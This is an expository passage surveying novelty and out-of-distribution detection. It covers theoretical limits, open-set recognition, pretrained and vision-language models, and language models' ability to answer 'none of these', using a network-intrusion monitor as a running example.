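No novelty score can beat chance on every possible new class. Suppose the known data are distributed symmetrically around 0, and that one new class is distributed like their upper half and another like their lower half. An equal mixture of the two new classes has the same distribution as the known data, so any score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on it. The AUROC of a mixture is the average of the AUROCs of its parts, so a score that does better than 0.5 on one class must do equally worse on the other. Scoring by x gives 0.75 for the upper class and 0.25 for the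 lower, and scoring by distance from 0 gives 0.5 for both.

Li and colleagues, who argue that detection methods answer the wrong questions, also show that a better model of the known data can be a worse detector. In their example, the known data follow N(0, 1), the novel data follow N(2, 1), and the detector models the known data as N(μ, 1) and flags samples with low density. Setting μ to 0 fits the known data perfectly and ranks samples by distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the fit gets worse, but the ranking approaches the ranking by x and the AUROC rises to 0.92.

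The reason is that, by Bayes' rule, the probability that x is new rises with the ratio q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of known samples and q(x) is the density of the new class. Known data can be used to estimate p but not q. For the attack at N(2, 1) the ratio is exp(2x − 2), which increases with x, and for the attack at N(−2, 1) it is exp(−2x − 2), which decreases with x.

Density also depends on the scale used to record the data, whereas the ratio does not. Suppose the durations t of known connections, in seconds, have the density e^(−t). The density is 0.90 at 0.1 seconds and 0.37 at one second, so the longer connection looks more unusual. If the engineers record the natural logarithm of the duration instead, the density at each point is multiplied by t. The values become 0.09 and 0.37, so the shorter connection looks more unusual, although the traffic is the same.

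Some researchers replace density with typicality, a measure of whether a sample lies where most of the known data lie. If each connection has 100 independent features that follow N(0, 1), nearly all connections lie about 10 units from the centre. A connection at the exact centre has the highest possible density, but its distance from the centre is unlike that of any known connection. However, the average of its features is 0, which is typical of known connections. Li and colleagues conclude that typicality, like density, depends on what one chooses to measure.

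### What a classifier learns from known classes

Engineers can choose what to measure for simple network records, but for images they usually leave the choice to a neural network trained on the known classes. Li and colleagues consider this the basic mistake. Training a network to separate trucks from cars does not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from both. A detector built on such a network can measure whether the features are unusual or the label is doubtful, but neither measurement tests whether the image comes from a new class.

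In one experiment, a network trained on small photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks labelled 95% of test images correctly. When it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

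These examples are deliberately hard because they have only two or three known classes, but the problem persists with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks against three collections of unfamiliar images, with each threshold set to accept 95% of known images. The confidence scores (softmax, maximum logit, energy and entropy) each missed over 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. Guessing would miss 95%, so the scores are better than chance, but they are a weak safeguard against new classes.

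They also found two reasons why distance scores make errors. For each collection, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both known and unfamiliar images, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier made errors, so the features lacked some of the information needed. The Mahalanobis distance did even worse because it also counts differences that are irrelevant to the new class. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped most with one collection made detection worse on the others, so engineers can't choose them without examples of the new class.

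Confidence scores also do a poor job of separating new classes from ambiguous images of known classes. A photograph that contains objects from several known classes has no single right label, so the network's confidence is low, as it should be. When new classes had to be distinguished from such photographs, the scores achieved an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Several popular remedies don't remove the underlying problem:

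- Outlier exposure helped a network to detect most new classes, but the network lost over 10% accuracy on known classes photographed under different conditions or with added noise. The network had learned to doubt unusual images, including ones it should have labelled.
- An extra "none of these" class worked only for new classes that resembled the examples. When the known classes were keyboards and porcupines and the examples were cups and skyscrapers, the network rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
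- Bayesian methods and ensembles estimate how uncertain a network is because it has seen too little data. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, but the chance of meeting a new class doesn't shrink with it.

Not every failure in the paper involves a new class, though. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the sentence pairs in SNLI, a dataset drawn from image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the model's training data, so the model was right to accept and label them.

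*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal reason why classifiers can miss even obvious outsiders. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another. The paper proves that a network which keeps only the information it needs for its labels will discard that fact. Real networks don't compress so completely, but the effect is visible. Among networks trained on medical images, even strong detectors missed 53% of handwritten digits while accepting 95% of the known images.

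Features from a network trained on varied images had the opposite weakness. They missed only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of new classes within the same domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use both kinds of features in turn. This handles the digits, but new diseases remain hard to detect.

### Limiting what a known class can claim

Instead of predicting where new classes will fall, engineers can restrict how much of the feature space each known class may take. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, proposed this in 2013, along with the open-space risk that Bendale and Boult later required every class to limit. Let f be a function that is positive where a classifier accepts samples for a class and 0 elsewhere. Its open-space risk is

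R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

where O is open space, which *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) describes as the space far from the known data, and S is a large ball that contains both O and all the training samples.

Suppose the monitor uses one feature that runs from 0 to 100, and the training samples for "normal" fill the range from 20 to 30. The engineers count everything more than 2 units from a training sample as open space, so open space is everything below 18 or above 32. A classifier that accepts every value below 50 as "normal" covers 50 units, of which 36 are open space, so its risk is 72%. A classifier that accepts only values from 15 to 35 covers 20 units, of which 6 are open space, so its risk is 30%.

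Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-Set machine makes this kind of change by adding a second boundary parallel to the first. But *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) points out that the accepted region is still infinite. With two features, for example, the boundaries enclose an infinitely long strip.

Later methods limit the accepted region. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes one that treats everything farther than a radius r from every training sample as open space. Its score falls with distance from the training data, so a threshold on the score bounds the accepted region. Bendale and Boult proved that a weighted sum of such scores can also have zero open-space risk, provided no weight is negative, and that the approach still works after a linear transformation of the features.

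A smaller region for the known classes excludes more known samples. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) describes open-set recognition as a balance between open-space risk and error on the training data.

A detector with zero open-space risk can still miss novel classes, because the risk measures volume, not probability. The attack at N(0, 0.01) falls entirely inside the region that known traffic occupies, so such a detector could accept every attack connection. The measure also depends on how well the features separate classes. If a network maps dogs to the same region as cats, a detector that knows only cats can accept dogs without any open-space risk.

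In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) say that open-set algorithms provably limit the risk from unknown classes, but they judge current techniques insufficient for handling unknown inputs, especially in deep networks. This concession is notable because the group includes Scheirer.

### When known data are enough

Learning theorists study when a detector trained only on data from known classes can succeed. Roughly, they call detection learnable if, with enough training samples, the detector's error gets as close as desired to the lowest error possible, whichever new class from a specified collection appears.

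Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that detection is not learnable if the detector must handle every possible new class. One obstacle is that new classes can overlap with known ones. For example, an attacker may log in with a stolen password and then behave like the employee who owns it. The right decision about such a connection depends on how common the attack is, which can't be learned from data on the known classes.

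The same difficulty arises with AUROC. Fang and colleagues prove that learning the best ranking requires one score that is best for every new class in the collection and for mixtures of them. No such score exists in the Gaussian example. The best score is x for N(2, 1) and −x for N(−2, 1), each with an AUROC of 0.92, but for an equal mixture of the two attacks it is the distance from 0, with an AUROC of 0.855. Training data from N(0, 1) alone cannot determine which of the three scores a detector should use.

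Forbidding overlap between known and new classes does not guarantee that new ones can be detected either. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* with an extreme kind of new class. Suppose known connections can last any time between 0 and 1 second, except for one exact duration that the attack always uses. However many known connections the monitor stores, nearly all durations remain unseen, and the attack could use any of them. If the monitor accepts unseen durations, it misses the attack, but if it rejects them, it also rejects nearly every later connection of a known kind.

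Garov and Chaudhuri show that if new classes make up a share π of the stream, no method can keep its error below π(1 − π) for every pair of non-overlapping known and new classes. A monitor that accepts everything as known has an error of π. So when π is 0.1%, no method can be guaranteed to remove more than one in a thousand of that monitor's errors.

These theorems concern detectors that evaluate each sample alone and never learn from the stream. A buffer would expose this attack immediately, because all its connections would last exactly the same length of time.

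Detection becomes learnable if the engineers know that every new class lies at least a distance τ from all known data. The monitor can accept a connection only if it is closer than τ to a training sample. It never misses a new class, because no new class comes that close, and its false alarms become rarer as the training samples fill in the known region. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this gap is unnecessary if the density of either the known or the new data is smooth enough and the engineers know a limit on how fast it changes.

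Their result doesn't show that the number of samples the monitor needs is practical. If each feature runs from 0 to 100 and τ is 5, cells 5 units wide divide one feature into 20 parts, four features into 160,000 cells and ten features into about 10 trillion. Real traffic occupies only a small fraction of these cells, but rare kinds of ordinary connections will still fall in cells with no samples.

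The assumed gap between known and new classes is harder to justify. Nobody can measure the distance to an attack that does not exist yet, and attackers have good reason to make it small. Fang and colleagues consider detection learnable for images when the new ones clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect a universal detection algorithm, which fits the evidence from Li and colleagues. In both papers, success depends on information about the new class that known samples don't contain, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest.

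### What unlabelled samples add

Some of that information is available once the new class has begun to arrive. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, start from a clean set of known samples and an unlabelled set from the stream. For any threshold u, let F₀(u) be the share of clean samples that score below u and F_m(u) the share of stream samples that do. If the new class makes up a share π of the stream, the share of its samples below u is

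F_new(u) = (F_m(u) − (1 − π)F₀(u)) / π

Suppose π is 10%, and 94% of the clean samples and 85% of the stream samples score below u. Then F_new(u) = (0.85 − 0.9 × 0.94)/0.1 = 4%. A threshold at u therefore catches 96% of the new class and wrongly flags 6% of known samples. Estimating these rates requires no labelled samples from the new class.

Unlike conformal p-values, which limit the false alarm rate, this method limits the miss rate, and its false alarm rate depends on the quality of the score. That rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9% on six standard datasets.

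Engineers need only an upper limit on π, the share of new samples, if new samples tend to score higher than known ones. But when the limit exceeded the true share by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, the false alarm rate rose by 1 to 34 percentage points.

The number of samples needed is a greater obstacle for a rare attack, because it grows with 1/π². If π is 10%, the formula requires about 315,000 clean samples and as many stream samples to be 95% sure of coming within 5 percentage points of the target detection rate. For the monitor's attack, where π is 0.1%, it requires about 3.5 billion of each, or 96 years of traffic. The formula is very conservative. In one simulation it required 6.4 million samples to guarantee a detection rate that 10,000 samples had achieved. With the same margin here, the monitor would still need 55 days of traffic. The attack would have to stay the same throughout,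 and Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues say that their guarantee is not appropriate against adversaries.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, estimate the new class's share instead of requiring a limit on it. They let the known classes become more or less common, but assume that the distribution of samples within each class stays the same. They also assume that each known class produces some kind of sample that no other class, including the new one, produces.

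For example, suppose 20% of normal connections are web requests of a kind that no attack makes. If such requests make up 16% of the stream, normal traffic must make up 0.16/0.20 = 80% of it. Similar calculations might give 10% for port scans and 4% for password guessing. The remaining 6% would belong to the new class.

Small errors in the estimated share of each known class add up, so with many known classes this subtraction badly underestimates the new class's share. Garg and colleagues instead estimate how the mix of known classes has changed, reweight the training data to match, and compare it once with the stream. Across seven datasets of images, text, cells and medical images, this improved accuracy by 10% to 25% over general methods for the same task.

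The result depends on the attack producing none of the reserved kinds of sample. If a sixteenth of those web requests came from the attack, normal traffic would make up 75% of the stream and the new class 11%, but the engineers would still estimate the new class at 6%. They could not detect the mistake from unlabelled data, for the same reason they cannot tell a new class from drift.

Drift also breaks the method. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, prove that once the samples within known classes may change too, no algorithm can guarantee better-than-chance detection, even with such reserved samples. They replace this condition with a stricter one, which requires that the new class not overlap any known class and that known samples in the stream stay within the region the training data cover, so that any stream sample outside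 that region must be new. Their method performs better than competing methods when the new class is small, but the moved backups violate its assumption because they fall outside the region covered by the monitor's training data.

Another approach is to let the classes overlap but assume a formula for the ratio between their densities, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*. The Gaussian attack has a ratio of this general kind, exp(2x − 2), with two numbers to estimate. The shares of all the classes can be recovered if the formula is right, but the estimates may be wrong if it isn't.

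### New classes without groups or names

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues don't require new samples to resemble one another. In their simulations, each sample had nine measurements, and three or four of them, picked at random, were unusually high in a new sample. There are 210 possible combinations, so 1,000 new samples would include only about five of each. A stream method with a minimum group size of 30 could easily find no group among them, while a method based on the overall distribution of scores doesn't need groups.

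Similarity among samples matters more for learning them as a class than for flagging them as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues point out that an "anything else" class is useful only if its members have something in common, and that this is often unrealistic. A driverless car, for example, may meet a different oddity each time. Engineers can train it to slow down for anything unfamiliar, but they can't train it to recognise a new class from ten unrelated oddities.

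The data may also not be enough to identify the class of a cohesive group. The forty similar connections may look the same whether an attacker or new backup software made them. If so, no change to the novelty score or the clustering would show which one did.

A group can be useful without a name. Denzler and colleagues mention biological data, where the unknown classes, such as unknown bacteria, are sometimes the most important. A laboratory can number an unfamiliar group and keep collecting samples of it long before anyone understands what it is. The classifier can learn the numbered group too, but a doctor can't tell from the number how to treat the patient.

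### How finely people draw the labels

A cat is new to a classifier of dogs but not to a classifier of animals, and the same is true of attacks in network traffic. Suppose a monitor's training data include password guessing over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, and attackers then start guessing passwords over FTP, a protocol for transferring files. If the monitor accepts 100 of these attempts as known, it makes no errors when the label is "password guessing", but its miss rate is 100% when the label is "SSH password guessing", because the attempts then belong to a new class.

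Making the labels finer or broader adds or removes new classes without any change in the stream. A list of two classes, "harmless" and "harmful", would cover every possible connection and make the open-world assumption false. But the monitor would be no better at recognising an unfamiliar attack, which would now belong to a known class but fall in a region that the training data covers poorly.

Labels also determine which examples a density score should flag as unusual. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of individual breeds will make every dog look far more novel than any cat. That suits someone looking for rare breeds, but it is useless to someone looking for other species, who should compare an animal with dogs or cats as a whole.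 Li and colleagues conclude that the user ultimately defines novelty, and that the definition may be hard to put into practice even when the user knows what it is.

Broad labels can hide changes. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a classifier for photographs of rooms, with the classes "shopping" and "workplace". Each class contains many types of room that have no labels of their own. If one type of shop becomes much more common in the stream, a detector may treat it as a new class, although the classifier's users would still call it a shop.

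Before tuning a detector, engineers should therefore decide which differences would change the response. If analysts would block SSH and FTP password guessing the same way, one label is enough, and separate alerts would waste their time. If the two need different responses, they should have separate labels even though the connections look alike.

### When a closed world is the better assumption

Denzler and colleagues observe that the closed-world assumption is valid and works in practice for many applications, such as reading printed characters. Alphabets rarely change, so nearly every character on a page belongs to a known class.

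Novelty detection has almost no benefit when nearly every character on a printed page belongs to a known class. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate wrongly rejects about 20 characters on a page of 2,000, and somebody has to check them all. The detector could catch unfamiliar symbols without rejecting ordinary letters only if there were a known gap between the classes, and smudged or unusual print tends to fill such gaps.

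Whether rejection is worthwhile depends on how common new classes are and on what mistakes cost. Let π be the share of new-class samples, d the share of them that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate. Rejection pays if

πd × (cost of a missed new sample) > (1 − π)f × (cost of a false alarm)

With d at 90% and f at 5%, a detector is worthwhile for the monitor, where the attack makes up 0.1% of the traffic, only if missing an attack connection does more than about 55 times as much harm as a false alarm. That is easily true for a company with valuable data. For a character reader with π at one in a million, missing a symbol would have to do about 55,000 times as much harm as checking a letter, and it usually does no more harm than a typing error.

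A closed-world classifier can still reject an input. Denzler and colleagues note that older pattern-recognition systems could include a rejection class for inputs that they couldn't assign to any known class. A character reader might use it when a blurred mark could be either an O or a zero. The softmax score measures this uncertainty between known labels well, and rejecting the mark doesn't require assuming that new characters exist.

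Even a seemingly fixed list of symbols can change, as it did when the euro sign came into use in the 1990s. Unlike a new attack, though, a new currency symbol is announced before it appears on many invoices, so engineers can add it to the training set without a detector.

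## Does training on very large datasets remove the problem?

A classifier trained only on its known classes may not learn the features that set a new class apart. Engineers can reduce this weakness by starting from a model that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images or text, usually from the internet. They then either train a small classifier on the frozen model's features or fine-tune the whole model on their own labelled classes.

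Pretrained features may already separate classes that are missing from the labelled training set. Xiao and colleagues found that frozen features from SigLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model, separated real unknown objects from background with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.64 for the object detector's own score. But pretraining does not change K, the list of known classes, so the classifier still gives every sample a label from K unless the system uses a novelty score to reject the sample.

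### Two meanings of "never seen"

A new class may be missing only from the labels, or from the pretraining data too. Suppose engineers use a model pretrained on web images to build a classifier of cats and dogs. Zebras are not among the classifier's labels, but the pretraining images almost certainly included them. A gadget that went on sale last week is missing from both the labels and the pretraining images.

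Li and colleagues, who argue that detection methods answer the wrong questions, tested how well the softmax scores of 54 image networks detected new classes. They used ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set of new classes drawn from the larger collection behind ImageNet-1K. Up to about 75% accuracy on the known classes, more accurate networks were generally better at detection. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best networks had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which is that larger collection, and then fine-tuned on the 1,000 known classes. Their AUROC was much higher than that of other networks with nearly the same accuracy, because their pretraining had included the "new" classes.

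Li and colleagues could trace this because ImageNet-21K has a published list of classes. Web collections rarely have one, and companies often keep the collections private, so engineers can seldom tell whether the new classes in a test were already in the pretraining data. A good score on zebras, which probably were, is weak evidence that a model will detect a gadget released last week or a network attack invented yesterday.

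### Larger models

Li and colleagues also compared 12 networks of increasing size, from ResNet-18, trained only on ImageNet-1K, to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, trained without labels on internet-scale images. To estimate the best AUROC that any score could achieve with each network's features, they again trained a linear classifier on known and new images together.

Detection improved with scale, but slowly. Even with the largest network, the AUROC of this ideal classifier on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, since a score can't use information that the features lack. A more flexible classifier might remove some of the error, because theirs could only draw flat boundaries.

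All six practical scores, including softmax, energy and the Mahalanobis distance, performed well below the ideal classifier at every size. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most helpful directions in feature space closed much of the gap, but engineers can't know those directions in advance. At a 5% false alarm rate, the maximum logit score missed 85% of the new images with ResNet-18 and 45% with the largest DINOv2 network.

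Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, are more optimistic. They tested frozen image and language models in 59 combinations of model and task, using two detectors that need no class labels. One measures a new sample's Mahalanobis distance from the average of all known samples. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and checks whether the region around a new sample looks typical.

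With features from BERT, an older language model, which detector did better depended on the dataset. With larger versions of DINOv3 and Qwen3, newer image and language models, both detectors improved and the difference between them almost disappeared. When the known classes came from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, and the new ones from CIFAR-10, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 94.3% with DINOv3, nearly matching networks fine-tuned with labels. However, the new classes were everyday things such as cats, ships and trucks, which almost certainly appeared in DINOv3's pretraining data.

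### Does the choice of score still matter?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 detection scores on a convolutional network, trained from scratch with three methods, and a pretrained vision transformer, which they fine-tuned. They used four sets of known classes and sorted the unfamiliar datasets into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the known images in CLIP's feature space. They then used statistical tests on the rankings to identify the scores that were tied for best in each setting.

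Which scores worked best depended on the network and on how unfamiliar the images were. On the convolutional networks, energy and maximum logit did best on datasets similar to the training data, while scores based on class averages and decision boundaries became more competitive on distant ones. On the fine-tuned transformers, the best scores in every group included some that measure how much of a sample's features is lost in compression.

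These changes followed the geometry of the features, such as how tightly each class gathers around its average. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier therefore trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of good scores from eight geometric measurements, using no unfamiliar images. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, the best score on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the ideal choice than the strongest single score. But on 47 ImageNet networks and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

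Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier may disagree with Barkley and colleagues because their set-ups differed. Barkley and colleagues compared two detectors on frozen models, whereas Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 and fine-tuned their transformers on small image collections. An engineer who fine-tunes a pretrained model still has to choose a score, with little guidance on which one.

### Classifying against a list of names

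Image-and-text models such as CLIP can classify without any labelled training images. The model turns the image and each class name into lists of numbers of the same length, called embeddings, and picks the name whose embedding is most similar to the image's. To change the classes, the user only has to type a different list of names.

Suppose the list is "dog", "truck" and "ship", and the image is a photograph of a cat. The similarities might be 0.25, 0.18 and 0.17. CLIP multiplies them by about 100 before applying softmax, so "dog" gets a probability of 99.9%. The model can already recognise cats, so if the user adds "cat" to the list, with a similarity of 0.29, that label gets a probability of 98%.

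A fixed list of names is still a closed set, as Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*. They tested six vision-language models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer was wrong. The best confidence score for each model separated correct answers from these forced errors with an AUROC between 80% and 85%. At a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, about half of the accepted answers were errors. Their figures imply that CLIP accepted about 69% of the images whose name was missing, and that LanguageBind, the best model, accepted about 53%.

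Listing every word in the dictionary does not solve this. When Miller and colleagues lengthened the list, the models became worse both at naming known classes and at rejecting others, since the models can also match images of a known class to the extra names. Dictionaries also have no names for attacks that nobody has discovered.

Even when a class name is on the list, a model may fail to match it to its images. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, collected 30,752 images for 560 phrases, including cultural items, fine textures and fictional things. They counted an image-phrase pair as recognised if its similarity exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold much as one would for conformal p-values, so that about 5% of ordinary reference images may exceed it for any phrase. All 37 models recognised fewer than 80% of the pairs, and fewer than 60% in a harder subset. In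 that subset, models from 2022 averaged 48% and models from 2025 averaged 52%.

These figures probably overstate how much the models fail to recognise. Luo and colleagues checked the images only for technical faults, so some may not show what the phrase describes. They also built the harder subset from images that an early CLIP model matched poorly to their phrases, which would tend to select mislabelled images.

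### Where flagging is nearly perfect

Some tasks that were once hard are now nearly solved. One successful technique, NegLabel, gives an image-and-text model extra names that differ from the known classes. The names come from WordNet, a large dictionary database. If an image resembles the extra names more than the known ones, the detector flags it as new. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) refines the choice of names. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes as known and iNaturalist plant photographs as new, the refined method had an AUROC of 99.73%, close to the maximum of 100%, and missed only 1.05% of the new images at a 5% false alarm rate.

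The same detector did worse on other photographs, missing 30% of the new images of places and 38% of the new images of textures. Even on iNaturalist, under 2% of its flags at that threshold would be correct if new classes made up 0.1% of the stream.

*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) examined how far such successes carry over by running seven detectors on 17 sets of known classes. Some of the tests were repeated with two image-and-text models other than CLIP. The maximum logit score missed only about 2% of the new images when the known classes were bird species, and under 1% when they were dishes of food. Many of the new images came from a general set shared by several tests, so most were probably easy to tell from a bird or a plate of food. But every detector missed more than 80% of the new images on at least one set of known classes.

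De la Jara and colleagues attribute the reversals to the different signals that the maximum logit and softmax use. The maximum logit uses how closely an image matches its best name, and softmax uses how far that match stands out from the remaining names. Bird photographs match their names closely, so softmax missed 23% of the new images while the maximum logit missed 2%. With ImageNet's 1,000 varied names, one name usually matches a known image clearly better than the rest, which favours softmax. Satellite images and line drawings match no name clearly, and softmax did little better than chance on them.

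NegLabel also failed outside the benchmark where it does well. Compared with softmax, it lowered the miss rate by 13.1 percentage points when the known classes came from ImageNet but raised it by 38.4 points when they were handwritten digits. About nine in ten of the extra names it used were the same in both cases, and few of those names help to tell a digit from something else.

De la Jara and colleagues combine the two signals with an existing detector's score by converting all three into percentiles among known images and using the lowest. A sample then has to look familiar on all three measures to pass. This reduced the softmax detector's average miss rate from 42.6% to 30.5%, which is still far from the results on birds.

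### Language models and "none of these"

Large language models, including multimodal ones that also accept images, can choose from a list of classes in the prompt or answer "none of these" if the prompt allows it, so they need no threshold. Most tests of these models don't measure this ability. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes three common formats. Two offer a list that always includes the correct class. In the third, the model answers freely, but the researchers convert its answer to the nearest class name in the dataset, so the result can never be a new class.

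In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the right answer is missing. They grouped five questions about the same passage, put all 20 answer options in one list, and deleted the correct answers to two of the questions. The instructions allowed the model to answer "none". For comparison, they also asked each question separately, with "none of these" among its options. The table shows results for five of the 11 models on QuALITY, a reading test.

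| Model | Answered without a right option: shared list | Answered without a right option: "none" printed | Wrongly declined: shared list | Wrongly declined: "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68% | 34% | 8% | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 44% | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

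Seven of the eight models with downloadable weights answered 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions in the shared list. Printing the option helped every model, but 10 of the 11 then declined more questions that did have an answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, though its rate was 17% on QuALITY and 38% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Eltahir and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning or set it to the lowest level, so the models may do better in normal use.

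Other tests had similar results. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six multimodal models on questions about videos with the correct option removed. The models gave "none of the above" very little probability and were about as confident in a wrong option as they had been before the removal. *None of the Others* (2025) tested older language models and found that replacing the correct option with "none of the other answers" cut accuracy by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model.

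Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, ran a test closer to novelty detection than deleting the correct answer from a multiple-choice question, where the remaining options were written to be tempting. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, a list of 150 kinds of customer request and let it answer "out of scope". It identified 85.6% of the requests that fit none of the listed kinds. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model that they had fine-tuned on labelled requests, including some out-of-scope ones, identified 58.1%. On requests that did fit the list, Claude was right 89.2% of the time and RoBERTa 96.0%.

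Out-of-scope requests made up 1,000 of the 5,500 in the test, and the comparison changes when they are rarer. The published scores imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 0.24%. If only 100 of 100,000 requests were out of scope, Claude would correctly flag about 86 and wrongly flag about 3,500, while RoBERTa would correctly flag 58 and wrongly flag 240. About 2% of Claude's flags would then be correct, compared with nearly 20% of RoBERTa's.

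*Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) found signs that language models detect unlisted requests less well when the list of known requests is longer. In one of its two datasets, every language model improved when a smaller classifier first shortened the list.

A language model's clearest advantage comes after somebody has identified the new class. Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the 150 kinds of request. It scored 96.8% on that half and 0% on the other, because it had no outputs for those labels. Claude scored 93.9% on the second half after receiving only the list of new labels. Adding a class this way takes a line of text instead of a training run, but Claude took about a second per answer, compared with 2.4 milliseconds for RoBERTa.
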